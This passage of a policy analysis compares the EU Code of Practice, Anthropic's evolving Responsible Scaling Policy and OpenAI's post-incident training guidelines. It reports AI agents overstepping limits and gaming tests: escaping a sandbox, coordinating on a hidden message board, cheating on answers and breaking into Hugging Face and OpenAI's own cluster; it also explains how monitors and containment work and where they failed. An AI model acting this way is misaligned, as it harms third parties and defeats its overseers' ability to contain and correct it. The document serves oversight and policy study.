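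For each of the four risks, the developer defines risk tiers, which are the same thing as capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached, so a developer whose model has passed every tier has to add another. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that companies will have to decide in advance which capabilities are unacceptable, rather than at their discretion around the time of release. A sample framework by METR (2025) includes capability tiers, safeguards for each tier and an estimate of when the company will reach the next one.

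Under the Code, the developer sets the tiers itself and must justify why its use of them keeps the risk acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin, because its tests may miss some of what the model can do, the model may improve after testing, and somebody may get round the safeguards. The Code requires only that the size of this margin be "appropriate".

The developer may continue to develop, use or release a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or can be expected to become so soon, the developer must add safeguards and assess the model again before proceeding. SB 53 has no such rule, and California's legislators had removed a similar one from SB 1047.

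### Safeguards and security

The Code requires appropriate safeguards throughout a model's life but gives only examples of them. One is filtering the training data, which a developer has to plan early because removing knowledge from a trained model is much harder than leaving it out of the data. Other examples are training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its inputs and outputs, and releasing it to a few vetted users first.

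The security rules are more concrete. Each developer has to set a "security goal" that names the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include insiders, and outside groups roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. This standard is close to the third of RAND's five security levels. The Code lists measures such as encrypting stored weights with at least 256-bit security and checking at least every six months who has access to them. It also counts the model itself as a possible insider, and lists sandboxing as the measure to prevent it from copying itself elsewhere.

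The list pairs each measure with the result it should achieve, and a company may substitute another measure that achieves the same result. It is a prescriptive rule with a performance rule as the alternative. The drafters could be this specific because encryption and access control work much the same way whatever the model can do. They had no comparable knowledge for a biological risk tier.

A company doesn't need to meet the security commitment if its model is less capable than one that anybody can already download. This exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little, but it makes less sense for containment, because a model can damage other people's systems during training even if a better one is free online.

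### Outside evaluators and the model report

A full assessment must include independent evaluators, who must be given enough access, information and time. The drafters consider 20 business days appropriate for most tests. A company may proceed without independent evaluators if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty.

It may also do without them if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. The first draft of SB 1047 allowed a similar comparison. Neither is much use to a company building the most capable model yet.

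The developer must normally give the AI Office a model report by the time it releases the model. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It also includes the test results, at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, any reports from outside evaluators, and a description of how the developer expects to improve the model over the next six months. The report is close to a safety case, but the AI Office receives it after training. The AI Office can therefore know that a training run is happening, and how the developer handles risk in general, without having seen the justification for that particular model.

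Developers update the report when something undermines the justification, such as a serious incident or a new tool that makes the model more capable. They must update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

### A run that crosses a tier

A hypothetical developer plans a pretraining run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, followed by several months of RL. It sets trigger points every 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, every two weeks of RL, and whenever the model is about to get a new tool. To measure cyberattack capability, it uses 40 private tasks, each requiring the model to break into a copy of a well-defended company network without help. The top tier starts at 20 tasks solved. The developer adds a safety margin of five, so it will treat a model that solves 15 as having reached that tier.

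The model solves 7 tasks after two weeks of RL, 11 after four weeks and 17 after six. When the margin is included, the model has crossed the tier.

The Code now requires the developer to take the result into account, and lets it choose between broader or deeper testing and a full assessment. A full assessment brings in outside evaluators and could easily take four weeks, which gives the developer a reason to choose further testing instead. The Code sets no deadline for that testing, and it is unclear whether the Code allows RL to continue in the meantime. If the score kept rising by six tasks a fortnight, the model would solve 29 of the 40 tasks after four weeks.

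When a model reaches the top tier during training, the developer may continue the run if the safeguards its framework lists for that tier are in place and it can justify relying on them. These might include a sandbox with no route to the internet and tighter limits on who can copy the weights. If the safeguards are not in place, the developer must not proceed with development until it has added them and assessed the risk again, which, read literally, means pausing the run.

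The rule on foreseeable risks arguably applied even sooner. At four weeks, the model had gained four tasks in the previous fortnight, and another four would have taken it to 15. A cautious developer would have started installing the extra safeguards then, although a less cautious one could say that two results are too few to show a trend.

The Code does not require the developer to tell the AI Office about the result at the time, unless a serious incident has also occurred. The Commission encourages informal contact during training, but the AI Office might first see the result in the model report months later.

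The developer could also respond by moving the top tier from 20 tasks to 30. Under SB 53 it would have to publish a justification, but nobody would have the power to reject it. Under the Code it has to give the AI Office the new framework and its reasons within five business days of approving the change, and the new tier must still keep the risk acceptable. The Commission can dispute whether it does, but the developer would have designed the tasks, the tier and the margin, so the Commission would need staff who understood them well enough to say what was wrong.

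### Tying the rules to the state of the art

The Code had to cover models that did not yet exist, so it relies heavily on the phrase "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, going beyond best practice. Developers must use tests, methods of estimating risk and techniques for drawing out a model's abilities that are at least state of the art. Using a test that was good enough in 2025 may therefore breach the Code in 2027, even if the Code's text has not changed.

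SB 1047's duty of reasonable care would have worked in a similar way, with a similar disadvantage. A developer cannot look up whether its test qualifies, and if the whole field is bad at measuring loss of control, even the best available test may be poor. The Code's safety margin is supposed to allow for that, but a developer cannot choose a sensible margin without some idea of how wrong its test might be.

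### A voluntary code

Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, although the Act's duties are binding. The Commission and a board of member states' representatives have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance in another way, for example by comparing its own practices with the Code's measures, and can expect more questions from the AI Office. Signatories may also receive lower fines. According to its text, however, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

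The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. PPC Land reported that Meta had declined to sign when the Commission published its guidelines. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either. These three companies still have to obey the Act if they place models with systemic risk on the European market.

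### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For that first year, it promised to treat signatories that fell short as acting in good faith. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, order changes, restrict a model's availability and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, whereas SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

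The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their safety duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers before the regulator, says that supervision had been very cooperative until then and that the requests were less simple than their title suggested. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

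The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which became public in July, had already raised doubts about how much the regulator would learn in time. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the Act through it, complained that the Union had found out from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. His complaint suggests that the AI Office had no independent way of noticing the breach. Under the Code, a signatory has to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, even if nobody was hurt. The complaint doesn't establish that OpenAI broke this commitment, because a company can publish a blog post before the five days are up.

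The chapter's lead drafters had worried about the regulator's capacity from the start. In 2025 they supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and asked for a separate team to follow developments in frontier AI, because nobody was then responsible for doing so.

### The standards that were meant to come first

The Act lets developers rely on the Code until there is a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under *Article 55*, following a harmonised standard gives a company something that signing the Code does not, a presumption of conformity, which means the regulator starts by assuming that the company has met the duties the standard covers.

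Two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the Union's AI standards. In 2023 the Commission asked them to deliver a first set by April 2025. That set covers high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, not frontier models. The work was still under way in late November 2026, when the Union's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how the standards were being developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

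The EU has postponed its rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other laws regulate (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the amendments mostly cosmetic and says they only gave the EU more time.

The original deadline was probably unrealistic. A European standard takes six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), but the Commission had allowed only about two. Standards committees work by consensus, which is slow even when an industry agrees on its methods. AI companies also had few settled methods for a committee to write down.

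A small group of appointed experts drafted the Code in only nine months. They consulted widely but didn't need everyone's agreement, and they left the hardest numbers for developers to set. They recommended reviewing the chapter about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. In October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average time to produce a standard from six years to four. At that speed, if the Commission requested a standard for frontier models today, it would be ready at the end of 2030.

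## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: standards promised ahead of the models

SB 53 and the Code of Practice both let developers set their own capability thresholds. Anthropic began doing so voluntarily in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which linked the training and release of its models to the safeguards it had ready. No other company has spent as long trying to write safety standards for models that don't exist yet. Anthropic has since revised the policy eight times and publicly explained most of the changes.

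### The 2023 design

Anthropic (2023) loosely modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Each ASL paired a degree of dangerous capability with the safeguards it required. ASL-1 was for models that plainly could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 was for the models of the time. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse beyond what search engines and textbooks already created, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks meant to show early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

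Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to secure the weights well enough that criminals would be unlikely to steal them and even a state would find stealing them expensive. Before Anthropic deployed the model, even to its own staff, world-class experts had to try to get seriously dangerous help from it and fail.

Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined because it thought that definitions written in 2023 "would almost certainly not stand the test of time". The higher ASLs would cover systems that did not yet exist, unlike biosafety levels, which cover existing pathogens. Anthropic promised to write the tests for ASL-4 before it trained its first ASL-3 model, the tests for ASL-5 before it trained an ASL-4 model, and so on.

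The policy also scheduled tests during a training run, based on "effective compute", roughly the computation a model would have needed if training methods had never improved. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase and aim to design the tests to give a warning while the model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. If the dangerous level is 600 units, the tests should give a warning at 100. A model that just avoids a warning at 99 units would be tested again at 396, still well short of 600. This safety margin depends on knowing roughly where the dangerous level is.

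If a test gave a warning and the next level's safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training until they were, unless it found that the test had been set too cautiously. If the model had already passed the next level, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called the pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as when a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe. But it stated in a footnote that catastrophic risks from other companies' language models would not make such risks acceptable in its own.

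### 2024: fixed tests give way to arguments

Version 2.0 followed in October 2024. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) called it more flexible and repeated the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The changelog in the version now in force, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), explains what the company gave up.

Anthropic's policy stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and instead required staff to argue, from the best evidence available, that a model was still far enough from each threshold. Anthropic explained that predefined tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Two months earlier, Calvin had given much the same reason for removing pre-specified tests from SB 1047.

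Anthropic also dropped the sixfold buffer, because nobody could say with confidence how big a buffer should be. It doubled the interval for assessing improvements made after pretraining to six months, because teams had been rushing to run tests when they could have been improving them. For safeguards, it replaced many named measures with required results, moving from prescriptive rules to performance rules. It also decided that the early signs of self-copying did not justify ASL-3 safeguards, so reaching that threshold would now prompt more testing and faster preparation instead.

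Anthropic had broken some of its own rules during the first year. It admitted in its log of updates that it had finished one round of tests three days late, left basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of some tests, and not designed the tests in one domain around the sixfold buffer. It concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance, whereas a regulator would probably have asked only for better tracking.

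Version 2.0 also added a threshold for models that speed up AI research. Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024 the computation used in training had grown 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms had contributed another 2.8-fold, and that improvements after pretraining had contributed another 3-fold. These multiply to about 35-fold a year. A model would cross the threshold if it caused two years of that progress in one year, or roughly 1,000-fold (35 × 35).

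In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out that effective compute has to be inferred from noisy benchmarks, and that a company that waits to observe 1,000-fold growth in a year will by then be progressing even faster. He conceded that it is hard to work out exact safeguards in advance. But he argued that vaguer requirements make the procedure for checking them much more important, and that Anthropic's procedure mostly left the decision to the chief executive and one other officer. He also doubted that the policy would be enough if other developers adopted it. This is a serious objection to using it as a model for legislation, because a law has to work on companies that would rather not comply.

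SaferAI, an organisation that assesses companies' risk management, called the new version weaker and vaguer. Stein-Perlman largely agreed, but noted that the old version had been less precise than people remembered. In the comments on the post, one critic first complained that Anthropic had abandoned specific security measures, but later decided that committing to particular measures would waste resources because nobody knew which would matter most.

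A new footnote in version 2.0 took the opposite approach to the one in 2023. If a rival passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, on the grounds that it would add little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

### 2025: acting on a threshold without knowing if it was crossed

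In March 2025, version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons. It also dropped the promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below. Anthropic explained that dangerous capabilities do not naturally come in groups, so it would be simpler to review the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

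In 2023, Anthropic promised to have tests for ASL-4 ready by the time it activated its ASL-3 safeguards. It withdrew that promise about two months before activating the safeguards in May.

Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the biological threat came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. The argument may well be right, but Anthropic made the change in the same month it first applied the standard, so outsiders have reason to wonder whether the company fitted the standard to the security it already had.

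The activation is the best evidence that the 2023 design could work. Anthropic (2026) recalls that in some cases the company applied the safeguards as a precaution, when models had clearly approached a threshold but it remained substantially unsure whether they had passed it. Its models had enough biological knowledge to pass most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

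A threshold that Anthropic sketched in 2023 led to real safeguards in 2025, even though nobody could say exactly where it lay. This was possible because the policy required the company to act unless it could show that the model was safe. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to build better classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic also says the ASL-3 safeguards came at a reasonable cost, and low costs make caution much easier to sustain.

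### 2026: the pause becomes conditional

In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the next threshold, for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would have liked. Two weeks later it replaced the policy with version 3.0. By then it had been using ASL-3 safeguards for about nine months, and ASL-4 was still largely undefined.

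Version 3.0 removed the commitment to pause regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic said that ambiguous test results had given it a weak case for persuading others to act, that American politics had turned towards competitiveness, and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. RAND, for example, had described its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose. It also argued that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of AI development.

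The policy now has separate columns for what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The columns differ most on automated research. The industry column calls for a strong argument that even state-backed thieves and malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive, could not use the model to cause a catastrophe. In its own column, Anthropic promises ambitious security research, central records of all critical development work, systematic tests of the model's behaviour and published reports on the results.

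For models past the automated-research threshold, Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. One is where it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is where it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. Neither promise applies if several companies are at a similar stage of development and one of them is careless, which is when a binding pause would have the greatest downside. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

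Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. The Wall Street Journal attributed the change to competitive pressure. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought this explanation was oversimplified but not wrong. He added that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments.

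The employee who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee conceded that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A critic replied that employees had talked about revising the policy as they learned more, which is very different from making it depend on what competitors do. The critic argued that if the policy had always been conditional, Anthropic could have written that down.

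The critic's argument is more convincing for the first version, whose only stated exception was for an extreme emergency. The defence improves after October 2024, because the footnote on competitors was public. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, think it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints, but worry that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

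In return for the weaker promises, Anthropic offered more disclosure. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The August report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), works through numbered claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which makes it much more like a safety case than the old lists of controls. Anthropic also sets itself public goals and grades its own progress. One goal was to be at least as good at finding ways round its biological safeguards as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

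### The research threshold arrives

Anthropic kept adjusting the threshold for automated research. Version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified that the threshold referred to doubling the rate of progress, not the productivity of researchers. Version 3.4, in July, excluded cases where AI sped up research but other factors slowed it down by as much. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The revisions in between gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, more power over outside reviews, and rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

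In November the company had to apply the definition. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on extensive access to private data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, so it also had to describe its risks to investors. On 2 November it told them that it might be about to meet the threshold, and that it had failed to notice such an acceleration in the past until afterwards, according to Ghosts in the Machine's news briefing *Anthropic* (2026). This is close to what Stein-Perlman had warned about two years earlier. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company announced it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress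 and the models it expected to build. In documentation dated the day before, it had concluded that its newest model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

Under the 2023 policy, a finding like this would probably have required Anthropic to pause unless the next level's safeguards were ready. Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold does not by itself require a pause. But if Anthropic withholds important information from the public version of a risk report that covers such a model, an outside expert must review the report.

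### OpenAI rewrites its framework

OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework, which the company uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes the decision to the Hugging Face breach and to a finding that the forthcoming Astra model might have reached the framework's "critical" threshold for cyberattacks.

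OpenAI paused work on Astra after this finding, so its threshold had some effect. But OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do. If a framework adds safeguards as capability rises, a company that underestimates a model's capability will not apply them when they are needed. Containment and monitoring during training may therefore need to apply regardless of test results. OpenAI has since made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for all RL on its more capable models.

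Revisions can also tighten a framework. *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in September Google raised the security level it requires for three types of dangerous capability and began tracking some risks at tiers below its existing red lines.

### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria and gave quotations and reasons for all 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54% (the "peer ceiling").

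| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification (finding risks) | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation (tolerances and thresholds) | 17% | 39% |

The ceilings are more useful than the overall scores for drafting a law. Companies already know how to appoint a risk officer or arrange an audit, and Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because other industries have done it for decades. The ceiling is lowest for analysis and evaluation, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable and turning that into a measurable threshold. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and most scored close to zero on looking for risks nobody had identified before.

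The study also found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and that many companies used phrases like "may consider" to keep discretion over important steps such as pausing. It concluded that the frameworks work better as tools for a company's own use than as a way for outsiders to hold it to account.

The scores measure whether a commitment appears in a document, not whether it is good or whether the company keeps it, and some of the scoring is subjective. The team worked at SaferAI, which had already criticized Anthropic's policy. The study predates version 3.0, so the policy that got the top score still contained the unconditional pause.

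### Learning or giving way

Anthropic's current policy still covers biological and other weapons, models acting on their own, AI research and the theft of weights, as the 2023 version did. It also keeps the basic idea that more dangerous capabilities call for stronger safeguards. In 2023 Anthropic also required experts to test ASL-3 models for help with cyberattacks, but the current table of thresholds has no row for them, although Anthropic's models broke into real systems during tests in July 2026. The company has rewritten or dropped nearly everything more specific: the tests, the buffer, the definitions of thresholds, the lists of security measures and the pause.

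One reading is that Anthropic revised the policy as it learned. It had said from the start that it would do so, and many of its reasons were technical and believable. A fixed test can go out of date within months, and the doubts about measuring AI research turned out to be justified. In the current policy, Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in great detail in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be needed. Anthropic had been trying for three years, so this is strong evidence against putting such details in a statute.

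On the other reading, a company that writes its own standards will relax them when they become expensive. Anthropic dropped its promise to define ASL-4 shortly before the definition was due, and dropped the unconditional pause as it approached a threshold it could no longer confidently rule out. The employee who led the rewrite had been pushing for it for about a year, so it was not a sudden reaction to the results of February 2026. But the push therefore began before Anthropic had activated ASL-3, when it had little experience of the higher levels to learn from.

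Both readings are partly right, but about different changes. Learning explains fairly well why Anthropic dropped the fixed tests and the buffer, but not why it dropped the pause, since uncertainty about which safeguards will work is, if anything, a reason to stop. Anthropic justified dropping the pause by pointing to its competitors, and a law that bound all of them would largely remove that concern. The company itself now recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

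## OpenAI's safety cases for training after the 2026 Hugging Face breach

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for the safety documents it thinks a developer should have to write before starting or continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI wrote them after its models had escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems. The guidelines deal with the training run itself, while most of the laws and policies described so far cover all of a developer's models at once or concentrate on release.

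### The breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The most capable was a research model that the company never planned to release. OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement that it had made the models less likely to refuse such work and had switched off the filters it uses in its products, to measure the most they could do. It ran the tests in a sandbox with no direct internet access.

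In its fuller account of 26 August, OpenAI traces the trouble to training. On 12 May an agent (a copy of a model working on its own task) left a note for other agents on a shared internal system, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet. OpenAI had not meant to allow either. One of its teams noticed both kinds of activity in late May, but the leaders who later handled the response did not know how significant it was. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board, and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue.

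On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the shared system. The security team closed the gaps it knew about, finished rebuilding the system on 8 July and let the tests resume. The agents regained internet access the same day. To find answers to their test questions, they broke into an application on the cloud service Modal and then into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers, took credentials and obtained a limited amount of private data. From 13 July they also attacked OpenAI's own network, and eventually gained full control of a research cluster.

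Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own systems and disclosed it on 16 July, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. An alert at OpenAI on 19 July led its investigators to the agents, and the next day they linked the agents to the intrusion, 69 days after the first note. OpenAI disclosed the link publicly on 21 July and reported no effect on customer data. It shut down the research model, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access to it.

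### Why the safeguards failed

Some of the test's tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the breach were among those 198. Agents that had no safe way to give up tried increasingly risky methods. Most had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they kept going because they had read online that the test also checked how an agent found its answer. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

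Training had probably made this worse. OpenAI reviewed a run that had contributed to the research model and found that agents searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools more often as the run went on. RL then reinforced the behaviour. Agents also became more likely to share data with each other without permission. Not all agents joined in, and some that found the message board wrote that the activity was unethical and left.

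OpenAI had good safeguards that it wasn't using in these tests. It later found that adding the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product could cut the rate at which a model attacked infrastructure during this test by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, but they covered only many frontier reinforcement learning runs and most internal coding agents. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate is a little generous, because OpenAI had improved the monitors by studying this incident.

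A developer has a good reason to switch safeguards off when testing a model for dangerous abilities, because otherwise it may learn only how well the safeguards work. But this makes the test one of the most dangerous things the developer does with a model before release. A safety plan therefore has to cover tests as well as training, and require stronger containment whenever a test removes another layer of protection. It also has to cover research models, since a law limited to models intended for sale would not have applied to this model.

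Most of what the public knows about the breach comes from OpenAI, which had the records and an obvious interest in how the breach was portrayed. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped check the facts. METR and Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to control AI systems, independently investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's.

### Two pauses

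OpenAI immediately stopped some work, including work with any frontier model in its research clusters that could run code or use tools with a route to the internet. It then restarted each type of work once that type met new security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer while it gathered evidence from smaller runs.

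After the breach, OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for RL and evaluations that involve tools, whenever the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors that need little compute check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which are slower and use more compute. If the investigators find that the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

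Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the models it covers. If a company spends $50 million on its agents' attempts during a training run, monitoring adds about $10 million. A company might reasonably hesitate to pay that if its competitors aren't paying for monitoring. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to enact safety and security requirements.

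The new arrangements were soon tested. On 20 September an agent training on a search task got round the network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work. That was much faster than in the summer, when weeks had passed, but still about five times the half hour that OpenAI had announced for its most serious alerts, if this was one of them. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, and published the guidelines during that pause.

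### The September guidelines

The guidelines have three parts: technical safeguards, how a company should run its training, and the investigation of incidents. OpenAI describes them as initial practices that it expects to change. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for a Chinese business news site, gives the fullest account of the individual items.

Under the first technical item, people and AI agents should check the training data and repair RL environments in which a model can score well by cheating. Developers should also tune the graders (the scoring programs) and watch for "metagaming", in which a model works out how it is being tested or scored and adjusts its behaviour to suit. The summer's agents did this when they tried to satisfy a check that did not exist.

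The second is containment. The developer should secure both the sandbox and the research systems that host it, in several layers, and keep paying or assigning people to attack them. It should also keep tamper-proof records of everything agents do in RL, evaluations and internal deployment. Investigators need these records after an incident, and they couldn't trust alterable ones if the suspected agent had full control of a research cluster.

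Third, the monitors need high recall, the share of real problems they flag. Suppose agents make a million attempts a day and 100 of these involve serious rule-breaking. A monitor with 99% recall catches 99 of the 100. If it also wrongly flags one harmless attempt in a thousand, it raises about 1,000 false alarms a day, or about ten for every real one. People who answer that many false alarms start to assume the next one is false too. This is presumably why OpenAI has AI investigators check the alarms before paging anyone.

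If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, training pauses automatically. This protects against an alert going unread overnight. It wouldn't have helped on 27 June, when people read the alert, understood part of it and let the evaluation continue. A stricter version would keep the run paused until somebody had explained the alert.

Under the rules on running a company's training, someone from another team first writes a dissent report on the training team's safety case, looking for flaws and estimating the risk separately. The training team must respond. The case then goes to several senior people, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.

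The leaders in charge of the run are responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that this should count in their performance reviews. The developer should also be able to trace every later use of a model that turns out to be misaligned (pursuing aims its developers did not intend). For example, if such a model has graded another model's work, the second model may have learned from bad grades.

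Internal oversight bodies, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, can read the safety case, and auditors must have enough access to verify it. The company also needs a plan to immediately pause every affected run if it discovers something that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw.

After a serious incident, researchers should look for the root cause by experiment. They might remove one ingredient of training to see whether the bad behaviour still appears, or replay a situation many times to see how often it does. They should post regular updates inside the company, and employees can apply to see the original records and samples of the model's output. The company should tell affected outsiders as soon as possible, and publish its findings and the changes it has made when the investigation ends. The American state laws covered above require a developer to report certain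 incidents to the government, but a public explanation of why a model misbehaved would be much more useful for helping other developers avoid the same mistake.

A legislature could enact most of this now without knowing what next year's models can do. It could require a second opinion, a veto, records that nobody can change, or a pause when an alert goes unanswered. The developer would still have to decide how many flawed environments are too many, what recall is high enough, and how much evidence of good behaviour justifies another month of training, and OpenAI's guidelines have not made these thresholds easier to set.

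### Stopping within 35 seconds

On 18 November OpenAI followed up the guidelines with *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes the measures it uses from training to release. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

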